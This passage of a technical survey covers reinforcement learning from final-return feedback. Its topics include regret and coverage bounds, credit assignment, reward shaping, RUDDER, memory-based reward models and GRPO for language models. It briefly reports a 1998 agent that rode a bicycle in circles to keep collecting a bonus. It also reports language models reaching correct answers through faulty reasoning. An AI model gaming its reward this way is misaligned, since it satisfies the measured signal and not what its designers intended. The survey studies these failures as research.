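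Other researchers let an adversary change the rewards between episodes instead of assuming a fixed distribution. With known transitions, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives an algorithm with regret of about √(H⁴SAK) and a lower bound of the same order. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that handle both cases. Their regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes if the rewards follow a fixed distribution, and as the square root of that number if an adversary chooses them.

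All these learners know which states they visited and which actions they took. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that sees the total reward but not the trajectory. This learner knows the result of each linear equation but not the coefficients, and its worst-case regret must grow exponentially with H.

Chatterji and colleagues begin with less informative feedback, the single "good" or "bad" label that depends on a hidden total z through the logistic function. The learner must find the weights that turn known features of the trajectory into z. Regret still grows like the square root of the number of episodes, but the bound contains the factor √κ, where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible values of z. κ is about 4 if z is always close to 0, about 150 if z can reach 5, and about 22,000 if it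 can reach 10. A trajectory with z = 5 already gets the label "good" 99.3% of the time, so the learner can hardly tell it from a better one.

### Learning from recorded runs

In offline learning, the agent receives n recorded runs and cannot act in the environment itself. Whether it can evaluate a new policy depends on how often the recorded runs contain what that policy would do, which is called coverage. The usual measure of coverage is the state–action concentrability C. At each step, every state–action pair has a ratio, which is the new policy's probability of visiting the pair divided by that of the policy that collected the data. C is the largest of these ratios.

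Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step the ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, so C is 2. For whole trajectories the ratio is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because only about one recorded run in a million takes the first action at every step.

With step rewards, a small C is enough for learning. Since a total describes a whole trajectory, many researchers expected return-only data to require coverage of whole trajectories. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it does not. They split the recorded runs in half, fit step rewards to the totals in one half by least squares, and use them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half. Any offline algorithm that needs step rewards can then take over. The error in a policy's estimated value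 is at most of the order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Apart from the logarithm, about H³C/ε² runs are therefore enough to get the error below ε.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A fitted reward function might overestimate the reward for one step and underestimate it for another, so that it matches every recorded total but fails on a new policy. In the two-step example, let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the left rewards, and f₁ and f₂ the errors in the right rewards. If the fit is good and all four combinations are in the data, every sum eᵢ + fⱼ is close to 0. Then e₁ and e₂ are nearly equal, and f₁ and f₂ are both close to −e₁. The errors nearly cancel for the new policy too, because they only move reward between left and right.

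The same reasoning applies to longer episodes. If the recorded runs pass through a state often, they combine the various ways of reaching it with the various ways of continuing. The error built up before that state must therefore be about the same for all common ways of reaching it. Jia and colleagues use this reasoning in a lemma showing that the average squared error in the totals under the new policy is at most about H³C times the error under the old one.

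The argument requires the policy that collected the data to be memoryless. Suppose the policy chose between the two actions with equal probability on the left, then always took the other action on the right. Each action would appear in half the runs in each state, but we could learn only x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁ from the totals. No number of runs would be enough to learn x₁ + y₁, the value of taking the first action twice.

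The result also helps less when the state contains the whole history, as it often does when a language model generates text. The last state then identifies the trajectory, so covering all states and actions is essentially as hard as covering all trajectories, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie determine how the number of recorded runs must grow with H. Their pessimistic algorithm judges each policy by the rewards and values least favourable to it among those that fit the data reasonably well. A policy that the data barely cover therefore gets a low estimate, and only the best policy needs good coverage. About H⁴C/ε² runs are enough to get within ε of the best policy, and no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in the worst case. The known lower bound for step rewards is H³/ε², so Ren and Xie conclude that having only a single label per run increases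 the data needed by a factor of H.

Their hard case is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the learner only has to find the better action at each step. To judge an action at one step, the learner compares the runs that contain it with those that do not. As a rough calculation, if the noise in the label has standard deviation σ, this comparison over n runs has a standard error of about 2σ/√n. If the real difference between the actions is of this size, the learner will choose wrongly at a sizeable share of the H steps and lose about H · 2σ/√n in total.

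| What the learner sees on the chain | σ | Runs needed | With H = 20 and ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step reward, each between 0 and 1 | up to 1/2 | H²/ε² | 400 |
| The sum of independently noisy step rewards | up to √H/2 | H³/ε² | 8,000 |
| Any label between 0 and H that equals the return on average | up to H/2 | H⁴/ε² | 160,000 |

The last row covers the noisy labels that Ren and Xie allow. A run with a return of 10 out of 20 might get a label of 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. On this chain, seeing only the sum of the step rewards instead of each one multiplies the data needed by a factor of H, and the extra noise in the label multiplies it by H again. A designer who can obtain an accurate total therefore needs much less data than in the worst case.

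Ren and Xie prove a similar bound for learners that see only which of two runs a person prefers. It has the same leading dependence on H "up to preference model constants", which depend on the smallest slope of the logistic function over all possible differences in return. If returns range from 0 to 20 and each extra point of return multiplies a run's odds of being preferred by e, the constant multiplies the number of runs in the bound by about a billion. The bound is useful only if the odds that a person prefers the best run to the worst are moderate.

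### Exploring with totals alone

An agent that chooses its own runs has to find good behaviour as well as evaluate it. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study this problem when there are too many states to list and the learner has to choose from a class of candidate value and reward functions. They measure the difficulty of exploration by coverability, the smallest C for which there is a single data distribution such that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as that distribution does. Their algorithm needs about C·D·H³/ε² episodes, where D measures the size of the function classes. This is about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

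The algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together, favouring pairs that fit the observed totals and give a high value from the start state. It then follows the corresponding policy for one step, two steps and so on up to H, each time switching to a fixed reference policy for the rest of the episode. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because a wrong reward estimate can keep sending the agent to places where it learns nothing that would correct the estimate.

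They also prove that learning from totals can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when episodes have only two steps, the transitions are known and the objective is a sum. In their example, the rewards depend on d unknown parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with totals grows exponentially with d.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. The agent picks a direction a in d-dimensional space, and z measures how closely a matches a hidden direction θ, from −1 for the opposite direction to 1 for θ itself. The first reward is z. The second is 1/2 − z if z is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The total is therefore 1/2 when z is at most 1/2, and z otherwise.

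A learner that sees the first reward gets a linear measurement of θ each time, so without noise it can find θ after trying d suitable directions. A learner that sees only the total gets a measurement that is not linear in θ, even though the total is linear in the two rewards. It learns almost nothing until it happens to pick a direction within 60 degrees of θ, and in 100 dimensions fewer than one direction in ten million is that close.

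This example is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee of about C·D·H³/ε² episodes, because no single data distribution can cover all the directions well, which makes C exponential in d. The guarantee for totals therefore depends on small coverability, whereas algorithms that see step rewards can sometimes rely on a simple formula for the rewards instead.

### Different scales for the same rewards

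It is misleading to compare the powers of H in these results directly, because the papers use different scales.

| | Range of the total | Label | Runs needed, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 0 to 1 | Exact total | H³C/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues | 0 to 1 | Noisy total | H³CD/ε² |
| Ren and Xie | 0 to H | Noisy label between 0 and H | H⁴C/ε² |

Ren and Xie's bound has the highest power of H in the table, but the lowest when all three bounds use the same scale. An error of ε on a scale from 0 to H is an error of ε/H on a scale from 0 to 1. Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε² therefore becomes H²/ε² on the scale from 0 to 1, and the other two bounds become H⁵/ε² on the scale from 0 to H.

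Even then, the bounds cover different problems, and C has a different meaning in each row. Jia and colleagues' main result requires the data to cover every policy under consideration, while Ren and Xie's requires them to cover only the best one. Chen and colleagues' C describes the environment instead of a data set. The rewards also differ, because when the total is between 0 and 1, one step can be worth as much as a whole episode, which is impossible on Ren and Xie's scale.

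### When every step must succeed

If the score is not a sum, a small C may not be enough. In Ren and Xie's main example, the score is 1 only if every step succeeds. Suppose there are 20 steps, each with two actions, one of which is right. There are then 1,048,576 possibilities for the sequence of right actions. The recorded runs come from a policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every step, so C is 2.

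Almost every recorded run has a score of 0, which rules out just one code. The learner would need about 727,000 runs for an even chance of seeing a single success. Ren and Xie prove that for any offline learner and n runs, there is a code for which the expected loss is at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

With H = 20 and 1,000 runs, this is 0.2495. Reducing it to 1/8 takes 262,144 runs, and each additional step doubles that number. An agent that chose its own runs would do little better, because it would still try one code at a time.

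A learner that sees whether each step succeeded needs only one run, because it can keep the actions that succeeded and switch the others. If it saw only the total number of successful steps, 21 well-chosen runs would be enough, as with any other sum.

In an intermediate case, the learner sees only where the first failure occurred. An agent that chooses its own runs can correct that step and try again, so it succeeds after at most 20 failures. This information is much less useful with recorded runs whose actions were chosen by coin toss, because half of those runs fail at the first step and very few get far enough to show which action is right near the end.

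The quality of the data matters just as much. If the policy that produced the recorded runs chooses the right action at each step 90% of the time, about 12% of its runs succeed, and the learner soon has examples to copy. C falls only from 2 to 1.11, but the difference compounds over 20 steps.

For scores other than sums, Ren and Xie identify tractable cases using two coefficients. The first, κ, is unrelated to the κ of Chatterji and colleagues. It is the largest ratio, over pairs of candidate reward functions, of their squared step-by-step differences to their squared score differences on the recorded runs. In the coin-tossing example, if two codes differ at one step, their rewards for that step always differ, but their scores differ on only two of the 1,048,576 trajectories, so κ is at least 524,288.

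The second coefficient, χ, concerns planning. A learner normally evaluates an action by combining its reward with the estimated score for the rest of the run. For a sum, changing the reward by 1 changes the result by 1, and χ is 1. For a product, if the remaining steps succeed with probability 0.001, changing the current reward from 0 to 1 changes the result by only 0.001.

If the score has a suitable recursion, Ren and Xie's algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to (κH²C + χH⁴)/ε², with further factors for the range and smoothness of the score. This is polynomial in H if κ and χ are. The learner must know the rule that combines the step rewards into a score. With step-wise feedback, κ is unnecessary because the learner need not recover the rewards from the scores.

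A small κ is more than a learner needs to find a good policy. As the two-step example showed, different step rewards can give every trajectory the same total. If the candidates include two such reward functions, κ is infinite even for a plain sum, although both functions give every policy the same value. Ren and Xie's separate theorem for sums avoids this problem by comparing only totals.

### Feedback several times per episode

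A designer who cannot provide a reward at every step may still be able to give feedback several times per episode. Du, Mannor and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and divide each episode into m segments of equal length. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to large environments in which the rewards depend on d unknown parameters. Both papers find that how much extra feedback helps depends on whether the learner sees sums or binary labels.

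If the learner sees the sum of rewards for each segment, splitting an episode into more segments barely helps in the worst case. With known transitions, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret of about d√(HK), whatever the number of segments. To see why, suppose an agent takes the same action in the same state 20 times per episode and wants to estimate its reward. If each reward has noise with variance σ², dividing the episode's total by 20 gives an estimate with variance σ²/20. With four segments of five steps, the agent gets four estimates, each with variance σ²/5, and their average again has variance σ²/20.

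The division can still matter. On the chain, where each step has its own unknown rewards, seeing the steps separately reduced the number of runs by a factor of H. In the hard case behind the lower bound, every step reward depends on all d parameters, so separating the steps doesn't separate the parameters.

When labels are binary, splitting a run into more labeled segments helps a great deal. Suppose the probability of "good" is the logistic function of a segment's total reward, and step rewards are at most 1. If a 20-step run gets a single label, a run with a total reward of 20 is labeled "bad" about twice in a billion runs, and one with a total of 19 about six times. The learner has practically no chance of noticing the difference. If each step had its own label, a step with a reward of 1 would be labeled "good" 73% of the time, and a step with a reward of 0 only 50%.

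Liu and colleagues' lower bound on regret contains the factor e^(H/2m) · √m when the largest possible step reward is 1.

| Segments in a 20-step episode | Factor in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 7.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few divisions. A human rater who judges four parts of a drive instead of the whole gives four times as many labels, but the factor becomes about 900 times smaller. Going from four labels to 20 makes it only about three times smaller again. The bound describes tasks in which nearly every segment has a high total. If typical totals are close to 0, where the logistic function is steep, even a single label for the whole episode can be informative.

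Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose the segments after seeing the trajectory. In their analysis, this brings at most a logarithmic improvement, and segments of equal length work best. Dividing 20 steps into 15 and 5 instead of 10 and 10 makes the 5-step segment easier to judge, but the labels for the 15-step segment become so uniform that the learner loses more than it gains.

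## Turning a final return into step-by-step learning signals

When a learner sees only the final return, it must work out which of an episode's actions, possibly hundreds, to take more often. This is called the credit assignment problem. Some algorithms apply the return equally to every action, while others first convert it into a reward for each step. If those step rewards are Markov, they may be unable to express some objectives that a score for the whole trajectory can.

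### Using the total as it is

Policy gradient methods start with a policy that has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. If G(τ) is the score of trajectory τ, the expected score J changes with θ according to

∇J(θ) = E[ G(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the derivative because they don't depend on θ. The score only multiplies this derivative, so it can be any function of the trajectory. In the XOR task, where Alice wants the agent to use each action in exactly one of two states, this formula gives the derivatives 1 − 2q and 1 − 2p from earlier, where p and q are the probabilities of taking a₁ on the left and on the right.

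The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then makes every action in it more likely, in proportion to the score. Learners usually subtract a baseline first, such as the average score, so that actions in below-average runs become less likely. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

The noise is still large. Suppose each of 20 steps has a right and a wrong action, the score is the number of right actions, and the learner chooses by coin toss at every step. The average score is 10. Among the runs with the right action at step 7, half score above 10, and those runs make that action more likely. But 32% score below 10 because of the other 19 actions, and those runs make it less likely. The learner needs many runs for these errors to average out.

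Many widely used algorithms reduce this noise with temporal-difference learning, which estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Huang and colleagues point out that this requires Markov rewards, while their own method, which chooses a robot's whole motion at once, does not. In the XOR task, both actions on the left earn 0 and lead to the same state on the right. A one-step temporal-difference learner therefore gives them the same value, even if q is 0.4 and starting with a₁ succeeds 60% of the time.

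The same thing happens when the score is a hidden sum. In the earlier two-step example with totals of 5, 3, 4 and 2, taking a₁ on the left always adds 1 to the total. But the total arrives only after the action on the right, where the state doesn't record what happened on the left. To a learner that sees only the current state, a delayed sum of Markov rewards is history-dependent. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) notes that the algorithms of its time had no theoretical guarantees for such rewards and performed poorly in practice.

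### Fitting Markov rewards to the totals

A learner can avoid this problem by estimating step rewards r̂(s, a) and training on those instead. The standard approach is the least-squares fit from the previous section, which minimises

L = E[ (G(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))² ]

If the score is a sum of Markov rewards, this works with enough varied data. In the XOR task, as shown earlier, the best fit predicts a score of 0.5 for every run when the four combinations of actions are equally common. Its mean squared error is 0.25, the same as that of the best prediction that ignores the actions, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

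The outcome is different if the learner keeps collecting new runs with its latest policy and fits the rewards to those alone. Let x₁ and x₂ be the estimated rewards for a₁ and a₂ on the left, and y₁ and y₂ those on the right. For a memoryless policy, the best fit then satisfies

x₁ − x₂ = 1 − 2q and y₁ − y₂ = 1 − 2p

These are the derivatives that the policy gradient uses. Once chance has moved p or q away from one half, the learner can follow the changing rewards to one of the two solutions. However, each fitted reward function is valid only near the policy that produced the data. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the predicted score is 0.98 for a₁ followed by a₂, 0.18 for either action taken twice, and −0.62 for a₂ followed by a₁. Alice considers the last sequence as good as the first, but it has the lowest predicted score.

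A simpler method, uniform redistribution, skips the fitting and sets the reward for each state–action pair to the average score of all the runs that contain it. This can rank actions incorrectly even when the score is a sum. Suppose the two-step data contain four runs that total 4 (a₂ on the left, then a₁ on the right), four that total 3 (a₁, then a₂), one that totals 5 (a₁ both times) and one that totals 2 (a₂ both times). Runs with a₁ on the left average 3.4 and runs with a₂ on the left average 3.6, so a₂ looks better there although a₁ is worth 1 more. Least squares would find the correct difference.

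Least squares is expensive for long episodes, because each update requires an estimated reward for every step of a run. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* proposes a compromise. For each update, the learner picks K of the T steps at random, adds up their estimated rewards, multiplies the sum by T/K and compares the result with the run's score. On average, this is the same as minimising

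L + (T²/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) · v

where v is the variance of the estimated rewards within a run, averaged over runs. With K = T the second term disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. With K = 1 the method gives uniform redistribution, apart from a factor of 1/T. In between, the penalty favours rewards that vary little within a run. With T = 1,000 and K = 64, the default in the paper, it is about 68 times weaker than with K = 1.

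The 2021 experiments trained simulated robots to move, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and 30 training runs per method. Randomised decomposition generally learned faster and found better policies than four other methods. In most environments it also did better than a version without the variance penalty. But the final score in every test was the sum of the usual step rewards, so the experiments did not test the method on scores that are not sums. The estimated rewards depend only on the current state and action, so in the XOR task this method would fail in the same way as least squares.

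### Which changes leave the best policy alone

A theorem from 1999 tells designers which extra rewards are safe to add. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. This never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from rescaling the original rewards, any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some environment.

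Over an endless run with γ below 1, the extra rewards cancel to a discounted sum of −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the start state, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best. If runs can end, the potential of the final state must be 0, or the agent may prefer to finish in one place over another just for the extra reward.

In the cleaning robot example from the first section, a bonus of 3 for leaving the dock made shuttling back and forth better than staying at the dock. The designer can offer the same bonus safely by setting the potential to 0 at the dock and 6 on the floor. With γ = ½, leaving the dock adds ½ · 6 − 0 = 3 to the reward, each step spent on the floor subtracts 3, and going back to the dock subtracts 6. The three policies are worth 0, 3 and −2, the same as without the bonus.

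Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures to bonuses that lack this form. In 1998, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward indefinitely. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted reward whenever the agent rode away from the goal.

A bonus of another form can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. Cleaning remained the robot's best policy with the plain bonus of 3, and only a much larger bonus changed that. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

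A simple version of the test applies to methods that redistribute a final score. Without discounting, every policy keeps its value if each trajectory's redistributed rewards add up to its original score. This holds for any trajectory score, even if the potential depends on the whole history. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this for conversations. Each turn receives the change in a potential that is 0 at the start and end of the conversation, and the last turn also receives the final score. The changes sum to 0, so the total is the final score even if the designer chose the potential badly.

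Discounting can break this guarantee. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposes moving reward to the events that explain an outcome while keeping the total the same. The learning algorithm then discounts the rewards. Suppose two equally long runs have final scores of 1 and 2, and the method assigns the first run's score to step 0 and the second's to step 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first run has a discounted return of 1 and the second about 0.70, so the worse run gets the higher return.

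Least squares and randomised decomposition fail the test whenever the score is not a sum, because they replace the score with an approximation. The designer could fix this by giving the agent the difference between the actual and the predicted score at the end of each run. In the XOR task, that difference would be 0.5 or −0.5. This would restore the right objective, but the whole signal would still come at the end.

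### Rewarding changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the final score throughout the run. Let gₜ be the prediction after step t, based on everything that has happened so far. The reward for step t is the change in the prediction:

r̃ₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁

The prediction before the first step counts as 0, so the rewards add up to the last prediction. An extra reward at the end makes up any difference between that prediction and the actual score. RUDDER therefore passes the test even if its predictions are poor, although this slows learning.

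Suppose an agent in the XOR task takes a₁ on the right with probability 0.4, and the network's predictions are perfect.

| Actions | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, then a₁ | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| a₁, then a₂ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| a₂, then a₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| a₂, then a₂ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The advantage of starting with a₁, which the temporal-difference learner missed, now appears immediately as a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.4. After either first action, the expected reward on the right is zero. For example, after a₁ it is 0.4 · (−0.6) + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is always zero, because the learner can then estimate an action's value by averaging its immediate rewards.

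The reward for a₂ on the right is 0.4 or −0.4, depending on the action on the left, so these rewards are not Markov. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution generally cannot be Markov. It can depend on just the current and previous state–action pairs, but only if the final reward was already Markov, so the state must store whatever the final reward depends on. But then a network could predict the final reward from the last state alone and give all the credit to the last step. To prevent this, they feed the network the changes between successive states instead of the states themselves.

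"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" (2018) compared a standard policy gradient algorithm with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, using three random seeds per game. With RUDDER, the algorithm learned faster on average in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. The improvement was greatest in games with long delays between an action and its reward, such as Bowling. The paper notes that RUDDER may not help when rewards are immediate, because training the network takes extra time, and that it can introduce spurious rewards.

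*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tests whether it is better to look for the decisive actions explicitly. In the test task, the agent decides at the first step whether to repair a watch, and learns 50 steps later whether it chose well. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. If the rates differ significantly between actions, it marks the decision behind the change and keeps a running average of the final returns that follow each choice.

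Across 20 random seeds, the new method needed 1,532 episodes on average to learn the task, and RUDDER needed 3,327. One of the new method's runs took 7,757 episodes, and the other 19 averaged about 1,205. The task suits the method because the state is small and fully visible, and only one decision matters. In the XOR task, the method would mark nothing, because the agent's position changes at every step whichever action it takes. A second test, with a language model, used only one seed per method, and Selvakumar does not treat it as independent confirmation.

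### Learning rewards from comparisons

Many systems learn rewards from people who compare two runs or short clips. The usual model, which Drago and colleagues illustrate with a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, makes the probability of preferring one run to another a logistic function of the difference in their returns:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σ r̂(τ₂) − Σ r̂(τ₁)))

Here Σ r̂(τ) is the sum of the estimated rewards along τ. The learner chooses the rewards that make the observed answers most likely. People never have to give a number, but the model still assumes that they judge a run by adding up Markov step rewards.

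Suppose a person compares runs of the XOR task and prefers a run with different actions to one with matching actions 90% of the time. The model can predict that "a₁, then a₂" beats "a₁ twice" only if y₂ is larger than y₁, but it can predict that "a₂, then a₁" beats "a₂ twice" only if y₁ is larger than y₂. If both comparisons are equally common, the best compromise is to make y₁ and y₂ equal, and likewise the two rewards on the left. The model then predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, as if the person had answered at random.

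A designer could easily mistake this result for inconsistent answers. Drago and colleagues note that when people can't choose between two runs, a common workaround is to blame irrationality and discard the comparison.

### Reward models with memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe the sum of independent step rewards as the de facto standard. They argue that someone who watches a video of a run may judge a later event differently because of an earlier one. They therefore add a memory h to the reward:

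G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The learner sees only the total for each run and has to learn both the reward function R and the update rule δ. Early and colleagues use a recurrent network for this and compare it with a Markov model that estimates each step's reward separately and adds up the results.

The models were tested on five tasks in which the reward depends on something the state doesn't show. In the first four, an agent moves around a plane for 100 steps, its state is its position, and it earns rewards in a treasure zone. The fifth is a simulated moon landing in which the craft must take off again after 50 steps on the pad. The table gives each model's mean squared error in predicting the total reward of new runs.

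| Task | What the reward depends on | Markov model | Best-performing memory model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed, when the treasure changes from −1 to +1 | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | Where the treasure zone has moved to | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | Whether the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | How long the agent has spent in a charging zone | 7.8 | 0.1 |
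| Moon landing | How long the craft has been on the pad | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The timer task shows why the Markov model fails. An agent that stands in the treasure zone from step 11 to step 40 earns −30, and one that stands there from step 61 to step 90 earns +30. If the agents visit the same positions equally often, the Markov model must predict the same total for both.

A model can predict the total well and still produce poor step rewards. Early and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to predict only the final total, then calculated step rewards from the changes in its output, as RUDDER does. In the timer task, the network's error was 3.2 for totals but 101.8 for step rewards, compared with 0.2 for the Markov model's step rewards. Its training had not required the intermediate outputs to be meaningful. RUDDER addresses this problem by training its network to predict the score at every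 step.

They then trained agents on the learned rewards and added the reward model's memory to the agents' state. With the best memory model, these agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and hidden information, and in two tasks they did better. Agents given the true rewards but not the hidden information performed poorly, like the coffee robot that could not observe the state of its reward machine.

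All the labels came from programmed scoring rules, not people. To imitate human error, the researchers swapped some labels between runs. With one exception, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the memory model did as badly as the Markov model did with correct labels.

Other researchers use attention, a neural network technique that weights parts of a sequence by their relevance. *Preference Transformer* (2023) models human preferences with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, so that a few critical moments can dominate a judgement. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, apply the same idea to final scores:

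Ĝ(τ) = Σₜ wₜ(τ) · rₜ(history up to t)

The weights wₜ depend on the whole run and average 1. If they are all equal, each is 1, and the score is the unweighted sum of the history-dependent rewards.

They tested this method on simulated robots with three kinds of delayed score, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods. The first score gives high step rewards extra weight. For example, with a sharpness parameter of 1, rewards of 1 and 3 give a score of about 5.5, while a plain sum would give 4. The second squares the sum of the rewards. The third squares each reward, keeps its sign, and adds up the results, so it is still a simple sum despite the paper's title. The signed square of a Markov reward is also a Markov reward, so a method that fits step rewards could in principle represent the third score exactly.

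Memory can also take the form of an automaton, as in a reward machine. In *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), a designer supplies an automaton that describes the task and replaces the person who compares runs. One version scores each run by the number of subgoals completed in the right order, minus a small penalty for the distance to the next one. A robot that has fetched the coffee but stopped two squares from the office ranks above one that stopped next to the kitchen without coffee. The learner uses only the ranking to fit a reward that depends on both the automaton's state and the environment's. The designer doesn't have to choose reward values but must know in advance what the agent needs to remember.

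Earlier methods learn the automaton itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) combine automaton learning with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and prove that some of the combinations eventually find an optimal policy. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the agent runs experiments to find out which histories lead to different rewards. It can start using its automaton before knowing whether the automaton is complete, and revise it when a reward contradicts it.

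## Language models and agents rewarded for final results

Developers who use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning often reward only the correctness of the final answer, as Kim, Wang and colleagues note in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026). The learner then gets return-only feedback, which does not depend on how the model reached its answer. The theorems about Markov rewards restrict such a learner much less than they restrict the cleaning robot, because the text so far includes everything the model has already written.

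### The text so far as the state

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. Two different texts never lead to the same state, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action can still depend on anything earlier in the text.

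Suppose a program writes two letters, each A or B, and Alice wants them to differ. This is the XOR task again, but the state after the first letter is now "A" or "B", so she can give a reward of 1 for writing B after A or A after B. In general, a designer can turn any score for a complete text into a Markov reward by giving the whole score at the last token.

An agent that runs programs or browses the web has a transcript of its actions and their visible results. If software shortens a long transcript to make room, the state loses part of the history. A reward that depends only on the shortened text then has the usual limit of a Markov reward, because it cannot distinguish histories that differ only in the lost part.

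The objective still depends on what the grader sees. A grader that reads only the last line must give the same score to all texts with the same last line. Training maximises an average score, so even a grader that reads the whole text cannot make a random mix of two answers score higher on average than the better one. If Alice wants a model to write "heads" half the time when a user asks it to toss a coin, she needs a grader that sees two independent answers at once and gives 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. If the model writes "heads" with probability p, the expected score is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

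### The same credit for every token

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The advantage of answer i is its score relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

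The algorithm makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) uses groups of five answers. If one is correct, the scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of 2 and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.5.

The correct answer may contain a wrong turn that the model later abandoned, and the tokens of that wrong turn also get an advantage of 2. If a wrong answer has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten steps get −0.5. As with REINFORCE, these errors in credit average out only over many answers. If all five answers are correct, or all five are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

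Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the plain policy gradient follows ∇p. The standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO instead follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

leaving aside the terms that limit how far the model can move in one update. For a single question this makes no difference to the best policy. Across many questions it does, because a gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much where the model succeeds 1% of the time as where it succeeds 50% of the time.

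### Experiments that grade the steps

In the language-model literature, outcome supervision means grading the result, and process supervision means grading the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared the two on grade-school problems. Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on step labels and needed less labelling. But sound reasoning required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them. The researchers reduced the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

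Lightman and colleagues used harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 solution steps, and the researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score 0.60. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller controlled comparison. The experiment used the reward models to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

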